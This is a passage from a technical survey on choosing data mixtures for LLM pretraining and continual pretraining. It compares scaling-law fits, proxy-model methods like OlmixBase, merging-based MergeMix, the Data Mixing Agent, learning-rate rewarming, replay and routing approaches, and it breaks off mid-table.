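Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, tried to measure these specific effects. Instead of training a large set of models, they collected 52 open ones, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose training mixtures are public. They then fitted a formula for each of 11 benchmarks:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}} \prod_k (u_k d)^{-\gamma_k u_k}$$

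*L*∞ is the loss that remains at any scale, *d* is the total number of training tokens, and *u*ₖ is the share of those tokens that come from domain *k*. If γₖ is positive, tokens from domain *k* lower the benchmark loss faster than tokens in general do.

The effect was largest for code. On HumanEval, the exponent on the amount of data was 0.45 for one full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. Doubling the data therefore removes 27% of the loss that more data can reduce when the mixture includes code, but only 12% when it doesn't. The formula explained 92% of the variation in HumanEval results with the domain terms, and 41% with only model size and total tokens.

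Hamidieh and colleagues also added a term for pairs, which credits a model with extra tokens when two domains appear together. The largest bonuses were for code with science and code with mathematics, and the clearest penalty was for mathematics with books. The evidence for these pair effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects of single domains. Adding the pairs raised the median share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%. Thirty of the models come from a study that deliberately removed data, and its versions include one without code and one without mathematics and code. None had code without mathematics, so they can't separate a bonus for the pair from the individual effects of code and mathematics. The estimate for that pair therefore relies on differences between families of models, which vary in many other ways.

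The researchers tested their estimates by using the single-domain effects to predict the best and worst mixtures for three benchmarks, then training small models on those mixtures. The table shows the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte, for models with 150 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Predicted best | Equal shares | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
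| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one every time, including with 30-million-parameter models. But equal shares did slightly worse than the predicted worst mixture on word problems, and in the smaller models they beat the predicted best mixture on instructions. The estimates are good enough to show which domains matter for a benchmark, but not to set exact shares. This test also left out the pair terms.

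### Olmo 3's short tests and full-length tests

For the midtraining stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tested each new source in a "microanneal", a short training run of 5 to 10 billion tokens on that source and web pages. They then combined the sources that did well into a full mixture of 100 billion tokens. To account for interactions between the sources, they trained a model on the whole mixture and evaluated it, which they call an integration test.

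Testing only full mixtures would have taken far too much compute. A 100-billion-token run uses as many tokens as ten or more of the short tests, and including or excluding each of 24 sources gives nearly 17 million combinations, even before setting their proportions. The short tests let many people try sources in parallel and drop the weak ones without using much compute.

But a source that helps alone may add little once similar sources are in the mixture. In the invented example where code helps mathematics, moving 20 points of share from web pages to code lowers the mathematics loss by 0.69 if the mixture has 5% mathematics. If it already has 25%, the same change lowers the loss by only 0.18, although it removes just as many web page tokens. A short test that mixes the new source only with web pages is closer to the first case, and the final mixture is closer to the second. The longer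 runs also show the effect of training on ten times as many tokens, including whether a small source still helps after the model has seen it several times.

If an integration test changes several sources in the mixture at once and the mathematics score falls, researchers can't tell from the result which source is responsible. The team's two skewed mixtures have the same limitation.

The team went through five major rounds, each time keeping the strong sources from earlier mixtures and adding the ones that had since done well in short tests. This is still tuning in sequence, but unlike in the invented example, where the ratios were frozen, the team retrained and re-tested the whole mixture in every round. It therefore had a chance to find sources that had stopped being useful, or had begun to harm another domain, before the final run.

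## How do developers find a good mixture without training every candidate?

Developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts task loss from each domain's share of the data, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Researchers have tested this procedure mostly for pretraining from scratch. For continual pretraining, newer methods use short training runs of the actual model, or a separate network that adjusts the mixture during training. With every method, developers still have to decide how much each task matters, and that decision can change which mixture is best.

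### Train, fit, minimise

Developers commonly train proxy models, which are far smaller than the target model and train on far fewer tokens. They train each proxy on a different mixture and measure its loss on a list of tasks. They then fit a formula that predicts the task losses from each domain's share of the mixture, and use it to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss without further training.

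Chen and colleagues set out a version called OlmixBase in *Olmix* and used it while developing Olmo 3. It fits a separate formula for each task *i*:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_i \cdot p}$$

Here *p* is the list of shares, *c*ᵢ is the loss that no mixture can remove, and *A*ᵢ holds one coefficient per domain. A negative coefficient means that more text from the domain lowers the task's loss, and a positive one means that it raises it. OlmixBase then solves

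$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{p_{0,j}}, \qquad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The first term is the average predicted loss over *n* tasks. The second penalizes mixtures that stray from the natural proportions *p*₀, which are each domain's share of all the available text, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The condition on the right limits the run to at most *k* passes over any domain's text, where *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens in domain *j* and *R* is the number in the run.

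An invented example shows what the penalty and the cap do. A developer has 90 billion tokens of web pages and 10 billion of code, and plans a run of 100 billion. The two tasks are programming, with a fitted loss of 0.5 + *e*^(−2*x*), and general questions, with a fitted loss of 0.5 + *e*^(−(1−*x*)), where *x* is the share of code in the mixture. The table uses OlmixBase's recommended penalty strength of 0.05 and a cap of four passes.

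| Rule | Code share | Passes over the code | Average predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted loss | 56% | 5.6 | 0.985 |
| With the penalty | 46% | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| With the penalty and the cap | 40% | 4.0 | 0.999 |

The two rules together take 16 points away from code and raise the predicted loss by only 0.014, because the curve is flat near its minimum.

### The evidence for OlmixBase's choices

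Earlier versions of the procedure differed in almost every detail, so Chen and colleagues tested the details one at a time. They used the 24 web topics from the mixture-reuse experiments as domains, and again judged each proposed mixture by the average benchmark loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it.

Chen and colleagues first tested how large the proxies need to be. They trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the two sizes ranked the mixtures, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Proxies with 1 million parameters reached only 0.73, too low to trust. Proxies with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens, reached 0.896, and OlmixBase uses that size. RegMix, an influential earlier method, recommends 1-million-parameter proxies, but Chen and colleagues found that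 the models in its public code were closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their tests.

With *m* domains, each formula has *m* coefficients and one constant, so fitting it takes at least *m* + 1 proxy runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error was close to zero in every case when they used at least three times the minimum, so they recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) runs. Earlier work had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of domains.

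For 24 domains, the rule gives 75 runs. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, all 75 together use less than 7% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

The best type of formula also depends on the number of proxy runs. With 25 runs, a power law predicted unseen mixtures best. The formula in OlmixBase was best with 75 or more, and the decision trees in RegMix needed more than 118 to fit well. This may be why earlier papers each reported a good fit for a different formula.

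Using one formula per task predicted losses better than fitting a single formula to the average, with a correlation between predicted and actual losses of 0.983 compared with 0.866. The benefit to the finished model was much smaller, with an average loss of 0.765 compared with 0.774. Three formulas, one each for mathematics, code and question answering, fit the proxies better than a single formula but gave a worse final loss of 0.777. Differences this small may partly be noise.

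A cap on repetition works better when applied only in the last step, not in the proxy runs too. When Chen and colleagues let the proxies train on any mixture and capped repetition at four passes only in the final minimisation, the finished model's loss was 0.765. Capping the proxies as well raised it to 0.786, probably because they then covered fewer of the possible mixtures. As the researchers loosened the cap, the share of software development pages rose steadily and the share of literature fell, so some literature had been included only because the cap limited scarcer text.

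The mixture chosen with a penalty of 0.05 produced the best 1-billion-parameter model, even though the penalty always raises the predicted loss. Minimising the predicted loss exactly tends to select mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates, and the penalty limits this effect.

For web topics, proxies that each left out some topics gave better results, perhaps because some topics should get no tokens. But proxies that included every source did better for whole sources, which developers have already chosen carefully.

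With the best mixture of this kind, which also reused old ratios, pretraining reached the natural mixture's final loss in about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000.

There is much less reason to expect small proxy models to predict a good mixture for a continued run than for one from scratch. A proxy trained from scratch has nothing to forget, so its losses can't show how much general text protects an existing skill. Pretrained proxies are hard to find because, as Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, open models rarely come with a matching small version. Ettinger and colleagues used 30-million-parameter proxies to mix Olmo 3's pretraining data, but they developed its midtraining mixture through short and full-length runs of the model itself.

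### When small models choose the wrong mixture

The rank correlation of 0.896 is between tiny proxies and a model of 1 billion parameters, which is itself small. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a case where the ranking seems to reverse in larger models. The team's three candidate mixtures for pretraining a family of models had the same share of multilingual text and differed mainly in their shares of web text, mathematics and instruction-style data.

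When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each mixture, the instruction-heavy one had the highest average score across 13 benchmarks at every checkpoint. The team suspected this lead would not last. Instruction-style text helps a model quickly, but it is scarce and its benefit soon levels off, while broad web text should help more as models grow. So the team predicted the scores of larger models in two stages.

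For each mixture, they trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded their losses on held-out text from several domains. They fitted a scaling law to each domain's loss and extrapolated it to models of 3.6, 7 and 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. To convert losses into benchmark scores, they fitted a linear formula for each benchmark on checkpoints of models with up to 7 billion parameters from earlier experiments. Each formula's inputs were the losses on ten held-out sets and the model's loss on its own generated answers, which takes little compute to measure and is a sign of whether the model can answer correctly.

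| Mixture | Web text | Mathematical reasoning | Instruction-style data | Measured, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted, 7 billion | Predicted, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | in between | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The predicted order is the exact reverse of the measured one. At 31 billion parameters, the web-heavy mixture is predicted to score best on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, and the mathematics-heavy mixture only on the two competition-style mathematics tests. The team based its production mixtures on the web-heavy one.

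This is a serious warning about small experiments, but the reversal is still a prediction. It extrapolates the scaling laws to a model about 20 times larger than any in the fit and a run about 340 times longer, and the web-heavy mixture's predicted lead over the mathematics-heavy one is only 0.7 points. The production models were all trained on descendants of the web-heavy mixture, so we can't tell from their scores how the other two mixtures would have done.

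In much smaller runs, Yuan and colleagues saw the ranking of some domains reverse when they increased the data tenfold. Power laws fitted to the short runs did not accurately predict the losses in the long ones.

### DoReMi and its Bayesian revision

Before automatic methods, developers set mixtures by judgment or by a simple rule. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe the common rules. One gives each domain a share proportional to its size (its natural share), and another gives all domains equal shares. Temperature sampling lies between them. It raises each natural share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With natural shares of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 gives 75% and 25%. Many developers still start from these rules because they take almost no compute and behave predictably.

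DoReMi, published in 2023, began the current line of automatic methods. It uses one proxy run and changes the weights during that run:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{p} \; \sum_i p_i \left( L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right)$$

*L*ᵢ is the proxy's loss on domain *i*, the loss labelled "ref" is a separate reference model's loss on the same domain, and the difference is the excess loss. Each step updates the proxy's parameters to lower the weighted sum and shifts the weights towards the domains with the largest excess loss. The final mixture is the average of the weights over the run. If the reference were the model as it was before continued pretraining, the excess loss on an old domain would measure forgetting, and the method would give more tokens to the domains the model had forgotten most. However, the published tests concern training from scratch.

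The weights swing widely because each step sees only a small, noisy sample of text from each domain, so a run must process a lot of data before their average settles. Yuan and colleagues tried to steady the weights with a method called ByDoRe. A small network uses the current domain losses to produce a probability distribution over mixtures, instead of a single list of weights. Training draws a mixture from that distribution at each step, and the network adjusts to lower the loss on a validation set.

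They compared the resulting mixtures by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 domains and averaging 13 benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Cost of the search (floating-point operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 45.75 | none |
| Web crawl text | 47.83 | none |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| ByDoRe | 48.50 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |

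ByDoRe's search used less than 1% of the compute that RegMix's did. Its lead in accuracy was only 0.28 points, and even training on plain web crawl text came within 0.7 points. The methods differed more in a harder case built around GitHub code and Enron emails, where ByDoRe scored 38.35, DoReMi 38.18, the hand-set weights 37.72, and RegMix only 33.15.

By contrast, *FastMix* (2026) rates methods that fit a formula to many proxies as generally stronger and more stable, but much more compute-intensive, than those that adjust the mixture weights during training.

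### Merging models to imitate mixtures

For a continued run, developers already have the model they want to improve, so they can experiment on it directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, do this with very little training. They make one copy of the model per domain and train each copy, called an expert, on 5 billion tokens from that domain alone. They then average the experts' parameters with different weights:

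$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k \, (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

θ₀ is the starting model, θₖ is the expert for domain *k*, and the weights αₖ add up to 1. Suppose two of the starting model's parameters are (1.0, 1.0), and they end at (1.2, 0.9) in the mathematics expert and (0.9, 1.3) in the code expert. Weights of 60% and 40% give a merged model with (1.08, 1.06). The merged model stands in for one trained on 60% mathematics and 40% code.

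The substitution works, to a first approximation, because each step of a run on a mixture follows the share-weighted sum of the domain gradients, and merging adds up the same steps afterwards. But merging leaves out how training on one domain changes the gradients of the others, and that error grows with the square of the distance the weights move. The real run in the experiment was 40 times as long as each expert's, so the theory alone isn't enough to conclude that the method works.

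To test this, the researchers grouped their midtraining data into mathematics, code, instruction data, and a fourth group of web pages and other text. They built 40 merged models, ran a large set of benchmarks on each, and fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the merging weights. They then used the weights with the highest predicted average score as the data mixture for a 200-billion-token midtraining run of an 8-billion-parameter model, which uses about 1.4 billion of its parameters for each token.

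| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Language | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 57.1 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Tuned by hand | 59.3 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 78.9 | 57.1 | 57.9 |
| RegMix, fitted to the hand-tuning runs | 59.7 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| MergeMix | 60.4 | 51.6 | 55.6 | 78.9 | 57.3 | 58.4 |

The hand-tuned mixture is a strong baseline, since the company had already used it for an earlier flagship model. MergeMix beat it by half a point, a margin better treated as a tie. But the hand-tuning took ten full runs, or 2 trillion tokens, while training the four experts took 20 billion, a hundredth as much. The search adds about a tenth to the tokens of the final run, plus the compute for benchmarking the merged models. OlmixBase's proxies would take even less compute, but they would be trained from scratch, while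 the experts start from the model that the developers will continue training.

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions more directly by running full midtraining on 12 other mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.92 for the overall score, 0.98 for knowledge, 0.84 for mathematics, 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language. Merging therefore predicts the order better for knowledge and the overall score than for code or language, and a developer worried about either of those last two skills should not rely on it alone.

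The merged models also showed how the domains interact. Code scores were best with nearly pure code, while mathematics scores were best with a mixture of mathematics, instruction data and web pages. The mixture found on the 8-billion-parameter model also beat the hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter version. This is a limited test of whether the mixture works at larger scale, because both models use about 1.4 billion parameters per token.

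Hu and colleagues developed a similar method, OP-MIX, for models that receive new domains one after another. When new data arrive, they train one LoRA adapter on each new domain and one on the old mixture, starting from the current model. They blend the adapters in many proportions, fit a formula to the resulting losses, and train the model itself on the best mixture. As in mixture reuse, they keep the ratios among the old domains fixed, so they need few adapters.

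The OP-MIX experiments used models with 150 to 530 million parameters, pretrained on web pages and then trained on five domains in turn, such as scientific papers and Reddit posts. OP-MIX performed nearly as well as retraining on all the data each time a domain arrived, with up to 66% less compute. With the 530-million-parameter model, it reduced forgetting by 27% on average compared with training on each new domain without replay. Using the blended adapters as the finished model was significantly worse than training on the mixture, so the adapters are useful for choosing a mixture but don't replace training on it.

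In pretraining tests with five domains, OP-MIX also reached 5 to 6% lower perplexity than *Olmix*'s proxy method. Hu and colleagues think this is because separate small proxies learn differently from the model they stand in for. But perplexity was measured on the training domains, while Chen and colleagues designed the *Olmix* method around benchmark answers.

### A network that changes the mixture during training

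The Data Mixing Agent is a small neural network that chooses a new mixture at regular points during continued pretraining. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Agent*, 2025) trained it on records of other models' training. They generated 384 random sequences of mixtures of general web text and mathematics, and trained a small proxy model on each sequence. After every change of mixture, they measured the probability the proxy assigned to correct answers on a general-knowledge benchmark (MMLU) and a mathematics benchmark (MATH).

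The agent has 2.1 million parameters. It takes in all the earlier mixtures in a run and the test results that followed them, and outputs the next mixture. The researchers trained it with a form of reinforcement learning that uses only stored records. The algorithm lowers its performance estimates for untried mixtures so that the agent doesn't favour them without evidence.

They then used the agent to guide the continued pretraining of 3-billion-parameter models that had seen only 100 billion tokens of general text. The runs had about 10 billion tokens of mathematics available and a total budget of 21 billion tokens. The table gives one model's results with a mixture of two kinds of data. Dynamic Batch Loading is an older method that changes the mixture according to the loss on each domain.

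| Training | General tests (8) | Mathematics tests (4) | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the continued run | 52.80 | 8.85 | 38.15 |
| Mathematics only | 41.37 | 32.80 | 38.51 |
| Dynamic Batch Loading | 50.65 | 29.20 | 43.50 |
| RegMix | 51.36 | 29.31 | 44.01 |
| Data Mixing Agent | 54.04 | 33.02 | 47.03 |

Training on mathematics alone lowered the model's score on the general tests by 11.4 points. RegMix's fixed mixture avoided most of that loss but scored 3.5 points lower in mathematics. With the agent, the model scored slightly higher in mathematics than the mathematics-only run and ended above its starting score on the general tests. On two other starting models, the agent's average was about 1.7 points higher than RegMix's, but its mathematics scores were lower than those of the mathematics-only run.

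The agent began with mostly general text, quickly raised the share of mathematics in the middle of the run, and brought back more general text at the end, settling near RegMix's fixed ratio. This schedule may not explain the gain, because the agent was compared with a ratio chosen by another method, and a fixed mixture with the agent's own average shares might have done as well. Wang and colleagues recalculated their mixture halfway through midtraining and found almost no benefit, because the new mixture was nearly the same as the old one. In pretraining from scratch, *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did gain from a changing mixture. It fitted its formula to the proxies' losses throughout training instead of only at the end, and beat RegMix with a quarter of the proxy compute.

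The 384 proxy runs and their tests took 1,996 GPU-hours, more than the 1,892 hours for the continued run in the table. Developers can spread this compute over several runs by reusing the agent, which transferred without retraining to other starting models and from mathematics to code. Yang and colleagues warn that it may do worse in a field far from general text, such as medicine. The gains would probably also be smaller for a strong open model, because all the 3-billion-parameter starting models were very weak in mathematics, and the first few billion tokens of mathematics help such models a lot.

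### Which tasks count, and how much

All these methods optimise a single number, and the developer has to decide what goes into it. Hu and colleagues let the user set the weight of each task, and MergeMix accepts any function of the benchmark scores. The defaults also contain choices that are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues give 52 tasks equal weight but count subsets of MMLU as separate tasks, so general knowledge counts for more than it would if MMLU were one task. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which uses merged models to choose pretraining mixtures, averages each candidate's rank across benchmarks, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points if no other candidate falls in between.

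The choice of benchmarks can push whole domains out of a mixture. The mixture selected with ByDoRe from 17 domains was 59% web crawl text and 31% Wikipedia, which left a tenth of the tokens for the other domains, including code. None of the 13 benchmarks Yuan and colleagues used to judge it tests programming or mathematics, so weakness in either would not have lowered its scores.

The agent's results on code show how much the weighting of the tests matters. Yang and colleagues report the average over ten tests, eight general and two on code, while the last column gives the two groups equal weight.

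| Training | General tests (8) | Code tests (2) | Average of all ten | Equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the continued run | 52.80 | 11.40 | 44.52 | 32.10 |
| Code only | 41.96 | 32.55 | 40.08 | 37.26 |
| RegMix | 49.47 | 26.35 | 44.85 | 37.91 |
| Data Mixing Agent | 50.86 | 28.05 | 46.30 | 39.46 |

Averaged over all ten tests, the model trained on code alone scored worse than the model with no further training. When each group of tests had equal weight, it scored 5 points better. The agent scored highest on both averages, but the model trained on code alone beats it if code counts for more than about two thirds of the total.

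## What reduces the damage besides changing the mixture?

Developers can also limit the damage by adjusting the learning rate, averaging the trained model with the original, training briefly on long documents, or keeping old and new skills in separate parameters. Each method either reduces how much the model learns from the new data or makes the model more expensive to run. Most, such as lowering the learning rate of the output embeddings or adding dropout, only widen the range of mixtures that work. Keeping two models and switching between them comes closest to removing the need for a mixture ratio, but so far only for one domain at a time.

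### Raising the learning rate again

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak. A continued run that stays at the low rate changes the parameters slowly, which protects old knowledge but slows new learning. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) tested raising the rate at the start of the continued run and then lowering it again.

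In one experiment, a 405-million-parameter model was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of texts, and then on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. In the runs with replay, Pile text replaced some of the German tokens, so the token budget stayed the same. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the continued training.

| Learning rate in the continued run | Replay | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
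|---|---|---|---|
| Kept low | none | 3.22 | 1.21 |
| Raised to half the old peak | none | 3.47 | 1.13 |
| Raised to the old peak | none | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| Raised to twice the old peak | none | 3.63 | 1.11 |
| Raised to the old peak | 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| Raised to the old peak | 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Raised to the old peak | 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Without replay, a higher learning rate lowered the loss on German but raised it on the Pile. With the higher rate and 25% replay, the model had a lower loss on both than the low-rate run. With 50% replay, it saw half as much German text, yet its German loss was about the same as in the low-rate run and its Pile loss was almost a point lower. A low learning rate is therefore a poor substitute for replay, while a higher one lets developers include more general text without the model learning less of the new domain. Each result comes from a single run.

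Replay also worked in a 10-billion-parameter model that moved from the Pile to SlimPajama, a newer and mostly English collection. With 5% replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.04 instead of 0.23, and the loss on SlimPajama was the same as without replay. The model averaged 47.68 across 13 benchmark scores, against 48.00 for one trained from scratch on both collections. But it scored nine points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (28.79 against 37.78). Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data caused this gap.

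Raising the learning rate does some harm by itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues continued training the smaller model on the Pile, with no new kind of text, its loss on the Pile still rose by up to 0.10 before it began to recover. That loss rose by up to 0.35 when they trained on SlimPajama instead, so the higher learning rate may account for more than a quarter of that early damage.

Developers can avoid the jump by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate came down. DeepSeek did this when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, and the model got much better at code while keeping most of its language ability. Ibrahim and colleagues also held the rate constant over several datasets and lowered it only at the end. This did about as well as raising and lowering the rate for each dataset, but all the datasets were pieces of SlimPajama, so the test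 doesn't show whether a constant rate limits forgetting when the domain changes. Kotha and Liang's schedule also kept the rate high until near the end, and it helped the new domain more than replay did.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on one domain at a time worked worse than training on a mixture, even with replay and a raised learning rate. They split SlimPajama into its seven sources and trained on them in order of size, from 156 billion tokens of web crawl down to 10 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each source, they raised the learning rate and then lowered it again, and they replayed text from all the earlier sources. They suspect that the repeated changes of domain and jumps in the learning rate made the model worse than one trained on the same text mixed together, and they recommend mixing the domains whenever possible.

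### Averaging with the original model

Runwal and colleagues tried two ways of repairing Granite-3.3's collapse on documents of 128,000 tokens after its midtraining on mathematics and code. One was to merge the midtrained model with the original, by setting each parameter to

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.15\,\theta_{\text{original}} + 0.85\,\theta_{\text{midtrained}}$$

Merging reverses 15% of every change made in midtraining, whether useful or harmful. For example, if midtraining moved a parameter from 1.00 to 1.20, merging sets it to 1.17. The other repair was 1,000 further training steps on long texts.

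| Granite-3.3 8B | Long documents | Code | Mathematics | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.09 | 2.07 | 8.95 | 22.56 |
| Midtrained | 6.46 | 10.71 | 44.99 | 19.02 |
| Merged only | 11.32 | 10.86 | 42.09 | 22.22 |
| Long texts only | 38.41 | 25.52 | 42.62 | 14.48 |
| Merged, then long texts | 42.16 | 25.54 | 44.48 | 15.82 |

The long texts restored 61% of the points lost on long documents, and merging beforehand raised that to 68%. Merging alone restored only 9% and lowered the mathematics score by 2.9 points. Together, the two steps left mathematics almost unchanged from the midtrained model, but the long-document score was still 17 points below the original model's. These are single runs of one model, so the 3.75 points that merging added could partly be chance.

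The code score rose from 10.71 to about 25.5 with or without merging, probably because Runwal and colleagues had added code examples with longer worked reasoning to the long texts. The repair stage therefore also involved choosing new data and how to balance it between domains. The science score fell 3 to 5 points below the midtrained model's. The test is so noisy that this drop means little by itself, but the score also fell in two further runs that updated only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

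It may be easier to prevent this kind of damage than to repair it. Runwal and colleagues midtrained the smaller Granite-4 Micro on pieces of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, with the same mixture and a similar token budget. Its older general average fell by 1.8 points instead of 3.1, while its MATH500 score rose from 79.40 to 82.47 and its science score from 34.34 to 38.89. Pieces of 32,000 tokens added little more. The comparison did not test performance on long documents, which longer pieces would be most likely to protect.

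Merging models is a poor substitute for training on a mixture. Ibrahim and colleagues merged two 10-billion-parameter models, one trained on the Pile and the other on SlimPajama. The best merged model averaged 41.94 on their benchmarks, against 47.68 for the model continued with 5% replay, which used the same amount of compute. Merging works better for pulling a continued model back towards its starting point, as it did for the German medical models.

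### A frozen model with added parameters

Domains interfere with one another because they share parameters, so another remedy is to freeze the old parameters and add new ones. Ganguli (2026) claims that one such method, TFGN, allows continual pretraining without replay or forgetting in models of up to 9 billion parameters. TFGN adds an overlay of extra parameters inside every layer. The whole model and the overlay first train together on English prose. TFGN then freezes the original model and trains only part of the overlay (about 470 million parameters in the largest model).

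The overlay is meant to steer updates from different domains into nearly separate directions without needing domain labels. Ganguli has not published the mechanism or the code and offers access under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

The smaller models trained on prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical abstracts, Chinese and JavaScript, in that order, with a billion tokens of each. The 9-billion-parameter models completed only the first three phases. Ganguli compared TFGN with ordinary further training and with LoRA, neither of which used replay.

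After the Python phase, the comparison models continued a prompt beginning "The history of artificial intelligence began in" with Python code or the text of a software licence. After the Chinese phase, they switched to Chinese in the middle of the answer. The TFGN models kept writing English, although some of it made little sense.

But the published samples come from comparison models that had trained from scratch on no more than a billion tokens of prose, so they had little English to retain. A small amount of replay would probably have prevented much of the forgetting. In the German runs, replaying 1% of the Pile more than halved the rise in loss on the Pile. Without a comparison that includes replay, the samples show only that TFGN is better than doing nothing about forgetting.

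Ganguli's main measure of forgetting is the average rise in perplexity on earlier domains, from the end of each domain's training phase to the end of the run. A model that learns little can score well on this measure because it has little to forget. The table gives the perplexities of GPT-2 Medium, a small pretrained model, after all six phases. Lower is better.

| Domain | TFGN | Ordinary training | LoRA |
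|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.9 |
| Python | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | 24.1 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 19.5 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Chinese | 13.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| JavaScript | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Average forgetting** | 13.5% | 54.1% | 39.3% |

TFGN forgot the least, but it finished behind LoRA in all six domains and behind ordinary training in five, even though the overlay more than doubled the model's size. Its forgetting scores also don't match its perplexities. Chinese perplexity is listed as 13.0 both after the Chinese phase and at the end, but the forgetting score implies a 19% rise.

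TFGN did better when the models were trained from scratch. Its final perplexity on prose was 31.4, compared with 67.4 for ordinary training and 59.2 for LoRA. It was also clearly ahead on biomedical abstracts, but far behind on both programming languages. Freezing the model protected what it had learned first but limited what it could learn later.

The claim at 9 billion parameters rests on a model that was built on Llama 3.1 8B and forgot only 0.7%. But the model also learned almost nothing in the mathematics phase, when a billion tokens of mathematics lowered its mathematics perplexity from 17.82 to 17.71. The only comparison model of that size had trained from scratch on half as many tokens. The published scores also begin after the prose phase, which retrained all of Llama's parameters without replay, so they don't measure how much of Llama's skill in code or mathematics that phase erased.

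Ganguli also reports that updates from different domains were at least 99.59% orthogonal. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure is roughly the sine of the angle between two gradients. Two gradients that overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, would still score 87%. Ganguli gives no comparable figure for an ordinary model, so it isn't clear that the overlay caused the separation.

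For practical use, Ganguli proposes mixing the later domains into the first phase to give the frozen model a broader base. The developer would then have to choose the proportions of that mixture, even if training needed no replay.

### Two models and a router

Another way to separate skills is to keep the original model unchanged and train a copy, called an expert, on the new domain. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) add a small router network that chooses between the two models for each token. CPR stands for critical-point routing, and a critical point is a token that the original model gets wrong and the expert gets right.

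To train the router, they ran both models on the expert's training answers and labelled the tokens. The router learns to call the expert at critical points and to leave alone the tokens that the original model already gets right. Tokens that both models get wrong are left out. When the system writes an answer, the original model processes every token, and the router uses its internal state to estimate the probability *p*ₜ that the expert is needed. It smooths this estimate over time:

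$$m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + 0.5\,p_t$$

When *m*ₜ is below 0.35, the original model chooses the token, and when it is above 0.65, the expert does. In between, the system blends their predictions, giving the expert a weight of *m*ₜ. If the router has full confidence in the expert after a long stretch without it, *m*ₜ is 0.5 at the first token, so the two predictions are blended equally, and 0.75 at the second, so the expert chooses the token. Switching abruptly at 0.5 instead lowered the average mathematics score from 58.2 to 52.0.

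The table shows four pairs of models, each with an average over three mathematics tests and three general ones. Ki and colleagues trained the experts in the first two rows on about 8,000 word problems. The other two experts came from elsewhere.

| Original model and expert | Mathematics: original | Expert | Routed | General: original | Expert | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, own expert | 40.8 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 61.4 |
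| Llama 3.1 8B, own expert | 38.3 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
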